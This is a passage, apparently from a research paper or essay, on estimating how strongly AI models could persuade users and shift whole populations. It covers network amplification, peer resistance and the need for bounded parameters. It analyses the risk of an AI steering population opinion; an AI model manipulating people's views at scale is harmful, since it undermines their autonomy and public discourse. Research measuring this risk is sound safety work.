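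The objection that experiments study people in isolation is just as serious. An experiment on scattered users leaves out both amplification through networks and opposition from friends who haven't adopted the new view, so its result could be too low or too high for a population. Models can represent these interactions and consider every permitted strategy, but they need values for w and λ that cover both present and future systems. Current experiments show that a weight of 0.01 for a full persuasive conversation is clearly too low on most of the issues tested, but they can't yet rule out values that are too high, which is necessary to set an upper limit on how far an assistant could steer a population.
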